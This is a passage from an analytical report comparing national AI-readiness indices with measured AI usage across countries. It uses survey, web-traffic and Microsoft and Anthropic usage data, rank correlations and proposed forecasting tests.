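| Working Conditions Survey | mostly early 2024 | workers in 35 countries | AI at work, with ChatGPT as an example | 12% |
| ECB | 2024 | workers in 11 euro countries | AI at work | 26% |
| Telephone survey cited by Henseke | 2024–25 | EU workers | "AI-powered tools" at least once in 12 months | 30% |
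| Eurostat | 2025 | everyone aged 16 to 74 | generative AI for work in the past three months | 15% |

Eurostat's 15% is a share of all people aged 16 to 74, including pensioners, students and others without jobs, so it isn't directly comparable with the 12% from the Working Conditions Survey, though Henseke treats the two as consistent. If six in ten people in that age group work, 15% of everyone is about 25% of workers, or twice the Working Conditions Survey's figure. A year of growth probably explains some of that gap, but it can't explain why the ECB's survey found 26% in 2024. The remaining explanations are the question asked, the countries covered and the people who agree to take part. The ECB's respondents answer online, month after month, and are probably more at ease with computers than people whom an interviewer visits at home.

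Phones are another possible explanation, because Microsoft has no direct record of AI use on them. Suppose, for illustration, that 18% of working-age Americans use AI on a computer and mobile web traffic is 0.8 times desktop traffic. Microsoft's formula then gives a total of about 30%. To reach 55%, another 37% of working-age people would have to use AI on a phone and never on a computer. Some people do, but more than a third is a large share, so phones are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

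Surveys do not always exceed Microsoft's estimates by so much. In the OECD's comparison for the last quarter of 2025, Eurostat's average was only about three points higher. The gap varies by country, and the web traffic estimates help show whether the survey or Microsoft's estimate is the outlier.

| Country | Survey: people who use AI | Microsoft, first half of 2025 | Semrush: internet users who use ChatGPT, April 2025 |
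|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 56% | 45.3% | 39.2% |
| Denmark | 48% | 26.6% | 42.4% |
| Ireland | 45% | 41.7% | 41.2% |
| United States | 55% | 26.3% | 28.9% |

For Denmark, the survey agrees with the web traffic data but not with Microsoft's figures. For the United States, the survey differs from both, probably because its 55% figure is based on a broader definition of AI use than Eurostat's. Alternatively, Americans may spread their use across Gemini and other tools that the ChatGPT figures don't count.

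The survey questions differ too much to rank the United States by its 55%, which is just below Norway's figure and above that of every EU country. Figures for workers show how such comparisons can mislead. Henseke cites 43% of American workers using generative AI in early 2026, which is below the ECB's 52% for the euro area. But Bick and colleagues, who surveyed American and European workers in the same study, found Americans ahead, largely because of differences in the workforce, the mix of firms and encouragement from employers. Their result deserves more trust than the comparison between Henseke's and the ECB's figures, though a European average doesn't show whether Americans are ahead of Danes or Norwegians.

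### How accurately people report their use

Few researchers have compared people's reports of their AI use with records of it. One small study, *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), asked participants what they mainly used chatbots for and then analysed their donated chat histories. Only 12 of 52 correctly named their most frequent kind of use. They tended to underreport asking the chatbot subjective, personal questions, which the study calls oracle use, and to overreport other uses. Of the non-oracle uses that participants ranked in their top three, 40% were actually in their bottom three.

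The participants were all chatbot users willing to share their conversations, so the study can't show how many people wrongly say they do or don't use AI. But it casts doubt on survey figures for what people use AI for, including Eurostat's split between private use, work and study. Embarrassment could explain some of the pattern. People may also not remember a quick question about a relationship as "using AI" the way they remember drafting a report.

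Research on social media suggests that people also have trouble reporting how much they use something. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), a study of TikTok users, summarises earlier work in which Facebook users overestimated their time on the site and underestimated their number of visits, and TikTok users overestimated their time on the app. Answers about how many hours AI takes up or saves probably contain similar errors. A yes-or-no question about the past three months is easier to answer.

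For AI, the closest figure to a correlation between the two kinds of evidence is the 0.63 that the OECD team found between its web traffic measure and Eurostat's survey. It compares countries, not individuals, so errors that are the same in every country don't affect it. Faulty answers alone are unlikely to explain the American gap. If 30% of adults used AI and all of them said so, more than a third of non-users would have to claim use wrongly for a survey to show 55%.

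### Scepticism and willingness to use AI

Opinion polls suggest that rich countries might use AI less than their readiness scores predict partly because people there like it less. The Economics Observatory draws on two sets of polls. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, 50% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 10% felt more excited than concerned, which made the United States one of the most sceptical countries. Ipsos found that people expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI in every country with a GDP per head below about $36,000, adjusted for local prices. Switzerland, the Netherlands and Norway were among the most cautious countries, but Singapore was both rich and optimistic.

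The European surveys suggest that this caution does little to reduce use. Norway and Switzerland have two of the highest shares of users in Eurostat's data, and the Netherlands ranks near the top for use at work. Among Europeans who had not used generative AI, 64% said the main reason was that they didn't feel the need, 14% didn't know how to use it, and only 7% cited privacy and security. Non-users make up two thirds of the population, so privacy and security concerns were the main obstacle for fewer than 5% of people.

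Within countries, the age groups that are less concerned about AI also use it more. In Greece, 18% of people aged 18 to 34 told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 59% of those aged 50 and over. More than four in five Greeks aged 16 to 24 use generative AI. Age could drive both attitudes and use, since students have more reasons to use a chatbot whatever they think of it.

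The American figures show a similar pattern. If both polls are right, at least 45% of American adults use AI tools but are not more excited than concerned about them.

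## How large the disagreement is and where it comes from

Attitudes are only one possible explanation for the gap between readiness and use, and judging the explanations requires knowing how large the gap is. Six countries are enough to show how to measure it. The table compares their 2023 AIPI scores with the usage estimates that Misra and colleagues published for June 2025. The IMF's AIPI scores come from two secondary sources, Tran's *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) for the United States, France and China, and the blog Mr Branding (2024) for the other three.

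| Country | AIPI score | People who use AI | AIPI rank | Usage rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.80 | 58.6% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Denmark | 0.78 | 26.6% | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| United States | 0.77 | 26.3% | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 0.73 | 36.4% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| France | 0.70 | 40.9% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| China | 0.64 | 15.4% | 6 | 6 | 0 |

For n countries, the rank correlation is

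ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n³ − n)

The squared rank differences add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108 ÷ 210, or about 0.49. All of that agreement comes from Singapore, which is first on both measures, and China, which is last on both. The other four countries rank in nearly opposite orders on the two measures. Their squared differences still add up to 18, but n³ − n falls from 210 to 60, so ρ = −0.8.

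Adding poorer countries has the opposite effect. According to NDTV, India scores 0.49 on the AIPI, Sri Lanka 0.43 and Bangladesh 0.38. Microsoft estimates their usage at 14.2%, 6.2% and 6.5% respectively, all lower than China's. With these three included, the rank correlation for the nine countries is 0.83, although the two measures disagree about Denmark, France, the United Kingdom and the United States exactly as much as before.

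These countries were chosen as illustrations, and a different choice would give a different result. For Singapore, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Austria, Lithuania and China, the correlation is 0.94. A fairer test uses every country near the top of the index. Mr Branding lists the 28 highest scores, but Microsoft has no usage estimate for five of those economies (Estonia, Luxembourg, Hong Kong, Iceland and Malta), and the IMF has since withdrawn Taiwan's score. For the other 22, the rank correlation between readiness and usage is −0.18.

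The 22 countries' ranks on the two lists differ by about eight places on average, compared with a little over seven for two random orderings. The United States is third on readiness and 18th on usage, Finland is fifth and 20th, and Denmark is second and 16th. Spain is last on readiness but fifth on usage, and Ireland is 19th and third. Adding just four poorer countries (China, India, Sri Lanka and Bangladesh) noticeably raises the correlation, to 0.28.

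### What national income does to the comparison

Richer countries have better broadband, more graduates and more effective governments, and their residents also use AI more. The *Global Automation Atlas* reports a correlation of 0.91 between the AIPI and the logarithm of GDP per head, and Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between GDP per head and usage. If income were the only link between readiness and usage, their correlation would be about 0.76, the product of these two figures. This estimate is rough because it combines two kinds of correlation and different sets of countries. Even so, a high worldwide correlation would be weak evidence that an index measures anything useful beyond income.

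Much of any worldwide correlation comes from the gap between income groups, as with the invented countries A to F. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* uses data on Claude to estimate that AI adoption in middle-income countries is about a quarter of the level in high-income ones.

A standard formula shows how much the correlation should fall when a group contains only similar countries:

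correlation in the group = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the worldwide correlation, and u is the spread of scores in the group divided by the worldwide spread. If r is 0.76 and u is 0.25, the correlation among the top countries should be about 0.28. The observed correlation is −0.18, but the usual 95% interval for 22 countries runs from about −0.6 to 0.3, which barely includes 0.28. The narrow range of scores can therefore explain why the agreement nearly disappears. It does not explain why readier countries would use AI less, and 22 countries are too few to show that they do.

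The published correlations closest to a worldwide test use a substitute for either readiness or usage. The *Global Automation Atlas* compares the AIPI with the share of a country's automatable tasks in which AI would play a central part. That share measures what AI could do in a country, not how many people use it.

| Countries compared | Correlation between the AIPI and the AI share of automatable tasks |
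|---|---|
| All 117 countries | 0.90 |
| All 117, after adjusting for income | 0.42 |
| Low-income | 0.72 |
| Lower-middle-income | 0.84 |
| Upper-middle-income | 0.90 |
| High-income | 0.50 |

The agreement is weakest among the rich countries, probably because their scores are close together. The Atlas instead attributes this to scores nearing a ceiling, but the highest AIPI score is only 0.80. Even the 0.42 may overstate the agreement. The Atlas gets its figures from a language model that judged 18,797 tasks for each country, with little information about the country except its name. If the model's answers reflected a general impression of how developed each country is, they would resemble a readiness index for that reason alone.

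The Milken Institute, an American think tank, replaces the readiness index with its scores for countries' institutions. It found a correlation of 0.85 between those scores and the percentage of businesses that use AI in more than a basic way. The chart has about 18 countries, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 0.9. The Institute's simple regression also doesn't separate the effect of institutions from that of income.

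*Beyond headcount and human capital* (2026), which proposes a way to measure a country's capacity for mental work, sensibly treats AI preparedness and AI use as related but not interchangeable. Its evidence is Fan and Nguyen's finding that income and regulatory readiness both predict how concentrated the value of AI is within a country. That finding is about who benefits from Claude, and it does not show whether better regulation brings in more users.

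### Possible causes of the disagreement among rich countries

The simplest explanation is that good conditions let people use AI without giving them a reason to. When the United States fell to 24th place, Microsoft wrote that leadership in innovation and infrastructure does not by itself lead to broad adoption. The World Bank's list of overperformers allows a small test of this explanation. It includes ten high-income economies whose AIPI scores are well above what their economic complexity predicts, and Microsoft has usage estimates for nine of them. Median usage in those nine was 34.5% in June 2025, against 33.5% in the other 13 countries in the group of 22. Economies with unusually good conditions for their level of development therefore had almost no extra use. But this explanation mostly restates the problem, because it doesn't account for why the French behave differently from Americans.

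Country size explains some of the surprise at the American figures. IP CloseUp's *Surprise Stats* (2026), an article on an intellectual property site, contrasts the leading role of the United States and China in building AI with their modest use of it. But national totals of research and investment are a poor guide to use per resident. The AIPI consists mostly of rates, so country size can't explain much of its disagreement with usage.

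The AIPI describes 2023, and usage has changed a great deal since, but the age of the index is probably a minor cause of the disagreement because most of what it measures changes slowly. American fixed broadband subscriptions, for example, rose from 30 to 38 per 100 people between 2013 and 2023, according to World Bank data in Tran's review. If the leading country has about 50, three more years of growth at that rate would raise the American AIPI score by roughly 0.001. Usage changes far faster. South Korea's rose by 43% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, according to IP CloseUp. An up-to-date AIPI would probably rank rich countries much as the old one does. Its survey indicators are the exception, since business leaders' opinions from before ChatGPT could have changed considerably.

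The contents of the index are a more serious problem, because the IMF includes no indicator of AI use and several that have little to do with it. After adjusting for income, the Atlas found that the AI share of automatable tasks had a correlation of 0.50 with the AIPI's score for digital infrastructure, 0.38 with human capital, 0.32 with regulation, and 0.07 with innovation and economic integration, which covers research spending, patents, credit and trade. This last component is a quarter of the AIPI's weight and may add almost nothing beyond income to an estimate of where AI is useful, though the language model's role in the Atlas makes this less certain.

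Readiness indices also leave out the kind of work people do, which affects how useful a chatbot is to them. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, managers, professionals, technicians and clerks make up 61% of workers in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique. Singapore's white-collar share is 73.8%, which may be one reason it ranks so high on nearly every usage measure. The mix of jobs helps explain differences between rich and poor countries, but it makes the American figure harder to understand, since most Americans have jobs that AI could help with.

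Language support fits the data better than most of the other causes. Among the 22 countries, Japan ranks tenth on readiness and last on usage, and South Korea ranks 13th on readiness and 19th on usage. Usage in both has risen since, and Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* links the rise partly to better AI in Asian languages. English-speaking countries tend to rank higher on usage than on readiness.

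| Country | Readiness rank among the 22 | Usage rank among the 22 |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 7 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 11 | 7 |
| Australia | 12 | 9 |
| Canada | 16 | 11 |
| Ireland | 19 | 3 |
| United States | 3 | 18 |

Five of the six English-speaking countries rank higher on usage than on readiness, as expected if English speakers had better tools from the start. The United States is the exception, so something else must lower its usage enough to outweigh that advantage. Language can't fully explain usage elsewhere either, because Norway, France and Spain use AI more than most English-speaking countries.

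Evidence on attitudes is mixed. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Is the Global South More Optimistic Than Prepared for AI?* that people in emerging and developing economies are more optimistic about AI than people in advanced economies, but their countries are less prepared for it. If optimism strongly influenced use, poorer countries would use AI more than their readiness suggests. Optimism may still have some effect that poor internet access and low incomes hide.

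*Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (2026) compares Denmark and Romania, the EU countries where the largest and smallest shares of people use generative AI. Danes are 28 to 45 percentage points more likely to trust their government, parliament and legal system. But Romanians trust AI as much as Danes do, or slightly more, so trust in AI can't account for the difference in use. The paper finds that differences in general digital skills, and in opportunities to use AI at work and in education, fit better. It compares only two countries using published averages, so it can't measure the effect of either. But digital skills are one of the AIPI's indicators, so at least one part of the index is consistent with the difference in use.

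### How far the usage measures agree with one another

So far the comparison has treated Microsoft's estimates as the truth about usage. Other sources name different leaders.

| Source | What it measures | Leading countries | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, June 2025 | Share of working-age people who use AI | United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Norway, Ireland, France | 23rd |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Claude conversations per working-age person | Israel, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea | 6th |
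| Semrush, April 2025 | ChatGPT visits per internet user | Luxembourg, Malta, Lithuania and Denmark in second to fifth place | 25th |
| Eurostat, 2025 | Share of people aged 16 to 74 who report using generative AI | Norway, Denmark, then Estonia, Malta and Switzerland | not covered |

Only Singapore ranks in the top five in both Microsoft's and Anthropic's data. South Korea ranked fifth on Claude use in the summer of 2025, when Microsoft ranked it 25th. The sources measure different things, so some disagreement doesn't mean that either is wrong.

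Microsoft's and Anthropic's measures of AI usage have a rank correlation of 0.36 across the 11 rich countries with published mid-2025 figures from both companies. France contributes most to the disagreement, ranking second on Microsoft's measure and ninth on Anthropic's. In the same countries, the AIPI's rank correlation is between 0.1 and 0.3 with Anthropic's measure, depending on how one treats tied scores, and at most 0.1 with Microsoft's. With so few countries, these correlations are not reliably different from one another, so the index may agree with each usage measure almost as well as the usage measures agree with each other.

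This limits how closely any index could match the usage data. Suppose that each usage measure equals true AI use plus an error, and that the errors are independent and of similar size. A perfect index of true use would then correlate with each measure at the square root of the correlation between the two measures. If that correlation is 0.36, the perfect index would reach only 0.6. The OECD team found a higher correlation, 0.78, between its web traffic measure and Microsoft's estimates across its 37 countries, which would let a perfect index reach 0.88. Random errors in the usage data weaken the agreement with readiness, but they would not turn a strong positive relationship into a negative one.

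Survey results match each other more closely. Henseke compared the share of workers who reported using generative AI with the share of firms that reported using any AI, and found a correlation of 0.87 across 31 European countries. In Italy, Portugal, Serbia and Bosnia and Herzegovina, workers reported less use than the firms' answers would suggest. AI that runs in systems employees never see may be common in those countries. Income probably raises this correlation too, since the 31 countries range from poor to rich, but the match is still reassuring because the two surveys had different respondents and questions.

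### Denmark, France and the United Arab Emirates

Denmark is the clearest case where an apparent disagreement comes mostly from the usage data. Eurostat's survey and Semrush's traffic estimates both rank it about where its AIPI score would, but Microsoft's estimate is much lower. Comparing Microsoft's estimates with Eurostat's shows that other countries have the same problem.

| Country | Microsoft, June 2025 | Eurostat, 2025 |
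|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 26.6% | 48% |
| Finland | 25.6% | 46% |
| Greece | 17.7% | 44% |
| Ireland | 41.7% | 45% |
| Bulgaria | 25.4% | 23% |
| Romania | 15.3% | 18% |

Denmark and Bulgaria are about one percentage point apart in Microsoft's data and 25 points apart in the survey. Ireland's figures in the two sources are close, so a difference in definition that affects every country equally can't explain the disagreement. Microsoft's adjustment for countries where few users share data could explain its low figures for Denmark and Finland. Whatever the reason, Denmark's readiness score seems to reflect its residents' use of AI accurately.

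The same explanation doesn't apply to the American figure, because Semrush's estimate for the United States is also low. Two countries can be close together below the same trend line for different reasons.

France, by contrast, ranks 22nd on the AIPI for readiness, but Microsoft placed it fifth for usage. Tran's figures, from the OECD's AI index and the World Bank, show where the American lead over France in readiness comes from.

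| Measure | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI score, 2023 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Research and development score, OECD, 2024 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Policy environment score, OECD, 2024 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Infrastructure score, OECD, 2024 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Jobs and skills score, OECD, 2024 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Research spending, share of GDP, 2023 | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| Fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people, 2023 | 48.7 | 38.1 |

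The United States has its largest lead over France in research, and the two countries score the same on jobs and skills. France has more broadband connections per person. If Microsoft is right about France, an index that gave research less weight would have predicted French and American use better. Tran warns against reading too much into such profiles, because they describe a country's resources but not whether people and organisations can use them.

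Other sources cast doubt on the French figure, however, because France ranks below the United States on both Claude use and visits to ChatGPT. Microsoft's list of AI services includes Mistral, a French company whose users don't appear in figures for ChatGPT or Claude. Those users could account for part of the difference, but no source gives their number. Either the AIPI or Microsoft may be wrong about France, and the evidence doesn't settle which.

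The United Arab Emirates leads Microsoft's ranking of AI usage by a wide margin, but it isn't among the 28 economies with the highest AIPI scores. Part of the reason may be that the AIPI includes an indicator of how much say citizens have in choosing their government. Comparing the country with its neighbours can rule out some explanations for its high usage.

| Country | GDP per head | Working-age people who use AI, June 2025 |
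|---|---|---|
| Qatar | $80,196 | 35.7% |
| United Arab Emirates | $49,041 | 59.4% |
| Kuwait | $33,730 | 17.7% |
| Saudi Arabia | $32,094 | 23.7% |

Nearly everyone in all four countries is online, so internet access can't explain the Emirati lead. Income can't explain it either, since Qatar is much richer, and the United Kingdom has almost the same GDP per head as the Emirates and a usage rate of 36.4%. Arabic is the official language of all four, although the Emirates' large foreign population may use English more. Government policy is a possible explanation that hasn't been tested.

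The Emirates are absent from Semrush's top 30, so there may also be less to explain than Microsoft's figures suggest. A household survey there using Eurostat's question would show which source is more accurate.

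## Which measures predict where AI is used

Among rich countries, the AIPI predicts AI use about as well as a random ordering would. This may be partly because it leaves out the kind of work people do. Three studies from 2026 instead score how far AI could do or speed up particular tasks or jobs, turn the results into national scores, and compare those scores with actual use.

### Exposure scores for countries

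In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan and colleagues calculate an exposure score for 141 countries:

exposure = sum of (workers in each occupation × that occupation's score) ÷ all workers

Suppose a country has only clerks, with an exposure score of 0.6, and farm workers, with a score of 0.1. If 70% of workers are clerks, national exposure is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. If only 20% are clerks, it is 0.20.

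The actual calculation uses 40 groups of occupations. The occupational scores come from researchers at the International Labour Organization, who asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks. Experts reviewed the answers, and a model trained on those answers scored the remaining tasks.

Each occupation has the same score in every country, so national scores differ only because countries have different mixes of jobs. The choice of occupational scores therefore matters little to the ranking of countries, which hardly changed when Murugan and colleagues substituted two sets of scores built on American job data (rank correlations of 0.99). National scores run from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. China, Canada and Saudi Arabia have no score because their employment data are not detailed enough.

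The exposure score predicts use well across the whole range of countries. A country with a score 0.10 higher than another's tends to have about 12 times as much Claude use per working-age person. India scores 0.217 and the United States 0.323, so the fitted line predicts about 13 times as much use in the United States. In August 2025, the United States' AUI was also about 13 times India's.

Murugan and colleagues then tested whether exposure helps predict use beyond what simpler measures already predict. The table gives the share of the variation in use that each model explains (R²). White-collar share is the percentage of workers who are managers, professionals, technicians or clerks.

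| Predictors in the model | Claude use (114 countries) | ChatGPT rank (88) | AI User Share (106) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 77% | 81% | 61% |
| White-collar share | 79% | 83% | 65% |
| Income per head | 84% | 87% | 60% |
| Income and exposure | 85% | 89% | 64% |
| Income and white-collar share | 86% | 91% | 67% |
| All three | 86% | 91% | 67% |

Exposure adds almost no predictive power once the model includes income and white-collar share, because white-collar share alone accounts for 91% of the variation in exposure. Adding white-collar share to income raises R² by about three points for Claude and ChatGPT and by seven for Microsoft's measure.

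Income best predicts Claude and ChatGPT use, while white-collar share best predicts AI User Share. But the columns are not directly comparable, because Murugan and colleagues put the three outcomes on different scales. They used the logarithm of Claude use, which makes differences between poor and rich countries dominate. A 13-fold gap, like the one between India and the United States, is about 1.1 on a base-10 log scale. A gap like the one between the United States and Norway in Microsoft's data for early 2026 (31.3% against 48.6%) would be only 0.19. A model could therefore reach an R² of 84% and still get the order of the rich countries entirely wrong.

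### How exposure orders the rich countries

That order can be checked for thirteen high-income countries: the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Norway, Ireland, France, Spain, the United Kingdom, Germany, Poland, the United States, Finland, Greece and Japan. The rank correlation between their exposure scores and Microsoft's estimates of AI use in mid-2025 is 0.21. It rises to 0.55 without the Emirates, which have the lowest exposure of the thirteen and the highest estimated use. Both figures are higher than the correlation of −0.18 between the AIPI and use in the larger set of 22 countries, but thirteen countries are too few to establish that exposure is the better predictor.

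Apart from Singapore and the Emirates, these countries also have very similar scores, from 0.301 in Spain to 0.333 in Germany. On the line that Murugan and colleagues fitted to Microsoft's data, that range corresponds to a difference in use of less than seven percentage points. Estimated use in the same eleven countries ranged from 16.7% in Japan to 45.3% in Norway. Rich countries have such similar mixes of jobs that exposure cannot account for differences of that size.

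Exposure makes the American figure a little less surprising. The United States ranks fifth of the thirteen countries by exposure, between the United Kingdom and Norway, whereas the AIPI, which scores countries partly on research spending and patents, ranks it near the top worldwide. But exposure still predicts more use in the United States than in Norway, France or Spain, while Microsoft estimates much less than in any of the three.

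Within a country, exposure is a better guide to who uses AI. Henseke analyzed each of the 35 countries in the European survey separately and found that more exposed workers were more likely to use AI in every one. The result was statistically significant in all but Romania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Kosovo, where few people used AI. He also replaced his own exposure index with an American one scored by human raters. Workers one standard deviation higher on that index were about nine percentage points more likely to use AI, or four points after he adjusted for skills, computer use and employment. Exposure reflects that a payroll clerk has more use for a chatbot than a bricklayer in any of these countries, but it explains less about why payroll clerks in two rich countries might differ in their use of AI.

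### Scores for delegating work to agents

Exposure scores mostly measure how much a chatbot could help with work. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) instead estimates how much work a person could hand over to an AI agent. Two Claude models rated 18,796 tasks on a four-level scale, from tasks where an agent has no useful role to tasks it could complete alone. The researchers weighted these ratings by employment in 146 countries. In high-income countries, 48.7% of employment is in tasks that people could at least partly delegate, compared with 22.5% in low-income ones.

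The resulting score correlates at 0.86 with Claude use per working-age person across 101 countries. The other job-based measures do about as well, which is unsurprising because the new ratings correlate at 0.93 with an established exposure index across occupations. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had stated in advance that a correlation above 0.80 with exposure would mean their ratings add little to it, and they reported that the ratings failed this test. They did not adjust the 0.86 for income, although income accounts for 71% of the variation in their country scores.

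The data did not support a preregistered prediction that middle-income countries would use AI less than their mix of jobs allows. The gap between the two measures was only 0.06 standard deviations larger in middle-income countries than in high-income ones, well within chance. Low-income countries used Claude somewhat more than their jobs would suggest, relative to high-income countries. Employment in poor countries is mostly physical work that an agent cannot do, so low use there need not mean that people are missing opportunities.

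Two features of the study weaken this conclusion. Claude models supplied the ratings and Claude users supplied the usage data, so the ratings may partly reflect which work suits Claude, as Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño acknowledge. The ratings also differed between the two models, with one rating 35% of the world's task time as at least partly delegable and the other 51%.

### Scores that vary by country

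The *Global Automation Atlas*, revised in October 2026, drops the assumption that a task is equally suitable for automation everywhere. Garg, Crosta and Baier had a language model judge each task separately for 124 countries. Checking land titles, for example, is easier to automate where the registry is digital than where it depends on a local official's memory. Their AI score, the share of a country's automatable tasks in which AI would play a central part, correlates with the AIPI at 0.90, or 0.42 after adjusting for income.

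They also compared it with use. ChatGPT use here means a country's rank by messages per person, and Claude use means use per person.

| What the AI score is compared with | Countries | Correlation | After adjusting for income, internet use and region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on ChatGPT use | 109 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Claude use per person | 95 | 0.66 | −0.12 |
| Share of ChatGPT messages about work | 105 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
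| Share of Claude use for work | 95 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The adjustment works like the one for income alone, but removes whatever income, internet use and region together predict. A correlation of 0.87 means the score accounts for about three quarters of the variation in ChatGPT rank. After the adjustment, it accounts for about 5% of what remains. Most of the original agreement therefore arose because rich, well-connected countries score high on both.

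Chance could easily explain the minus sign on the adjusted figure for Claude, since with 95 countries the usual 95% interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.1. The adjustment also removes any effect that works through internet access, along with any differences between regions such as northern Europe and East Asia. The falls after adjustment show that the score adds little to a forecast that already includes income, internet use and region, but automatable work could still affect use.

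The last two rows move in the opposite direction. Rich countries have higher scores but also more personal use of AI, which lowers the share of use that is for work. Controlling for income probably reveals a relationship that this effect had partly hidden. It makes sense that a score based on work tasks would predict what people do with AI better than how many people use it.

A finer comparison weakly supports this reading. Garg and colleagues tested whether the same activity takes up a larger share of Claude use in countries where it has a higher automatability score in the Atlas. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with only 0.02 standard deviations more relative use for single tasks, and about 0.2 for broad categories of activity. The estimates became imprecise when activities were weighted by use.

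### A test on European firms

Correlations describe how well a score fits existing data. A stricter test is whether the score improves predictions for countries the model has not seen. Garg and colleagues ran this test on Eurostat's figures for the share of firms using AI, with 206 observations covering nine industries in 23 countries.

Their basic model used the AIPI and exposure scores for each industry that were identical in every country. They fitted it to 22 countries, predicted AI use in the 23rd, and repeated this until they had left out each country once. They then added the Atlas's country-specific AI score and ran the same test again. They compared the models by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses.

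The error fell from 11.7 percentage points to 10.8, and the predictions improved for 19 of the 23 countries. The 95% interval for the improvement is 0.5 to 1.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The improvement is modest, at about 8% of the original error, and an error of nearly 11 points is large when only 20% of EU firms used AI even in 2025.

Three further checks limit what the gain means:

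- Garg and colleagues shuffled the country labels to see whether the Atlas ranks industries within a country better than another country's scores would. It did not do so reliably (p = 0.30).
- They removed each country's and each industry's average, leaving only details such as whether Danish construction firms use AI unusually often for Denmark and for construction. The correlation between the score and actual use was then −0.30, so the Atlas pointed the wrong way on average.
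- They left out industries one at a time instead of countries. The improvement shrank from 0.9 points to 0.04.

The Atlas therefore helps predict which countries have many firms using AI, but not which industries within a country stand out for their AI use. Garg and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

A second test gave a similar result, using a World Bank survey of the technologies that firms use, which covers much more than AI. Country-specific scores had an error of 11.4, compared with 13.1 for fixed industry scores, and they improved predictions for 11 of 12 country groups. But with the averages for countries, industries and business functions removed, the score accounted for less than 0.1% of the remaining variation.

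For a forecaster, the choice of baseline matters more than these checks. The Eurostat model had no separate term for national income or for how many firms used AI the year before. Adding the Atlas score to the AIPI shows that the AIPI omits something useful, but a simpler figure might have supplied it equally well. The Atlas also used the language model to judge conditions in each country "around 2026". The model's training data may have included reports about AI use in Denmark or Romania, in which case the predictor would already contain some of the outcome.

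### Predicting levels, growth and advanced use

Fan and Nguyen provide the best evidence that part of a readiness index helps predict the level of AI use. They used three samples of Claude conversations to model the value of the time AI saves in 86 countries, as a percentage of each country's GDP. Higher income on its own predicted larger savings. When they added the AIPI's regulation score, the size of the service sector, internet use and other factors, the association with income disappeared and the regulation score became the strongest predictor.

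Fan and Nguyen acknowledge that their model may be unable to separate regulation scores from income, because the two rise together. They left out the AIPI's other three dimensions because those follow income too closely to test separately. Their outcome measure also gives more weight to work in well-paid occupations. The regulation score consists largely of general ratings of law and government, so the result supports a link with good government more than with AI policy in particular.

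Growth in AI use is harder to predict. No known study tests an older readiness index against later growth. Fan and Nguyen come closest, combining the AIPI, which describes 2023, with changes between August 2025 and February 2026. However, they studied changes in how narrowly the benefits of Claude are spread across occupations, not in how much people use it. The regulation score predicted the level of that concentration, but neither the score nor income had a detectable effect on its change. Concentration fell faster in countries where English is an official language, though the model accounted for only 14% of the variation.

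World Bank economists found that richer countries added more ChatGPT visits per person between 2024 and 2025, but their analysis included no readiness index. Extrapolating from recent growth is also risky. Anthropic (2026) calculated that use per person would equalize across American states within two to five years if the trend continued, but the convergence had slowed by its next report.

Growth in AI use can also come from events that an index with 2023 data could not have recorded. Better Korean-language models and the Ghibli craze were behind South Korea's jump in 2025, and The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate* also lists a new national AI law as a cause.

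Advanced use may have different predictors again. The Milken Institute's *Examining the Gap Between AI Use and Impact* reports a correlation of 0.85 between the quality of a country's institutions and firms' use of AI beyond basic applications, with the strongest association for transparency and public governance. About a fifth of firms in Belgium, Ireland and the United Kingdom had gone beyond basic uses, compared with roughly a tenth in Greece and Poland.

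Eurostat found that 44% of people in Greece and 45% in Ireland used generative AI, but Irish firms were about twice as likely to have reached that stage. Institutions may explain the difference, but Ireland is also much richer and has many technology companies. The figures for firms come from surveys by Strand Partners and Amazon Web Services, which sells the computing that such firms need.

The ranking is very different if advanced use means how much reasoning each paying user gets from a model. Pakistan and Vietnam are among the leaders in reasoning use per ChatGPT Plus subscriber, but both have an exposure score of 0.225, roughly in the lowest quarter of countries. A country's mix of jobs can predict how many people have a reason to use AI, but not how intensively a small group of programmers will use it.

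### Testing an index against the future

The Eurostat test leaves out one country at a time, which is not the same as forecasting. *Beyond headcount and human capital* lists as a limitation that its method "holds out countries, not future years". Predicting Denmark's use in 2025 from that of 22 other countries in the same year is a different task from predicting its use in 2027.

A fair test would begin by fixing the predictors at one date. For example, a researcher could take the AIPI with its 2023 data, and each country's income and AI use in the first half of 2025, and then predict use a year or two later:

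later use = a + b × earlier use + c × income + d × readiness + error

The researcher would estimate a, b, c and d on one period, such as mid-2025 to mid-2026, and use them to predict the next. They would then do the same without the readiness term. The index is useful for forecasting if including it reduces the errors in the later period. A large estimate of d in the first period wouldn't be enough, because adding a term never worsens a model's fit to the data used to estimate it.

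Past use is likely to be the hardest baseline to beat. The table compares Microsoft's later estimates with a forecast that increases every country's mid-2025 AI User Share by about 18%, the growth in the world's share by early 2026.

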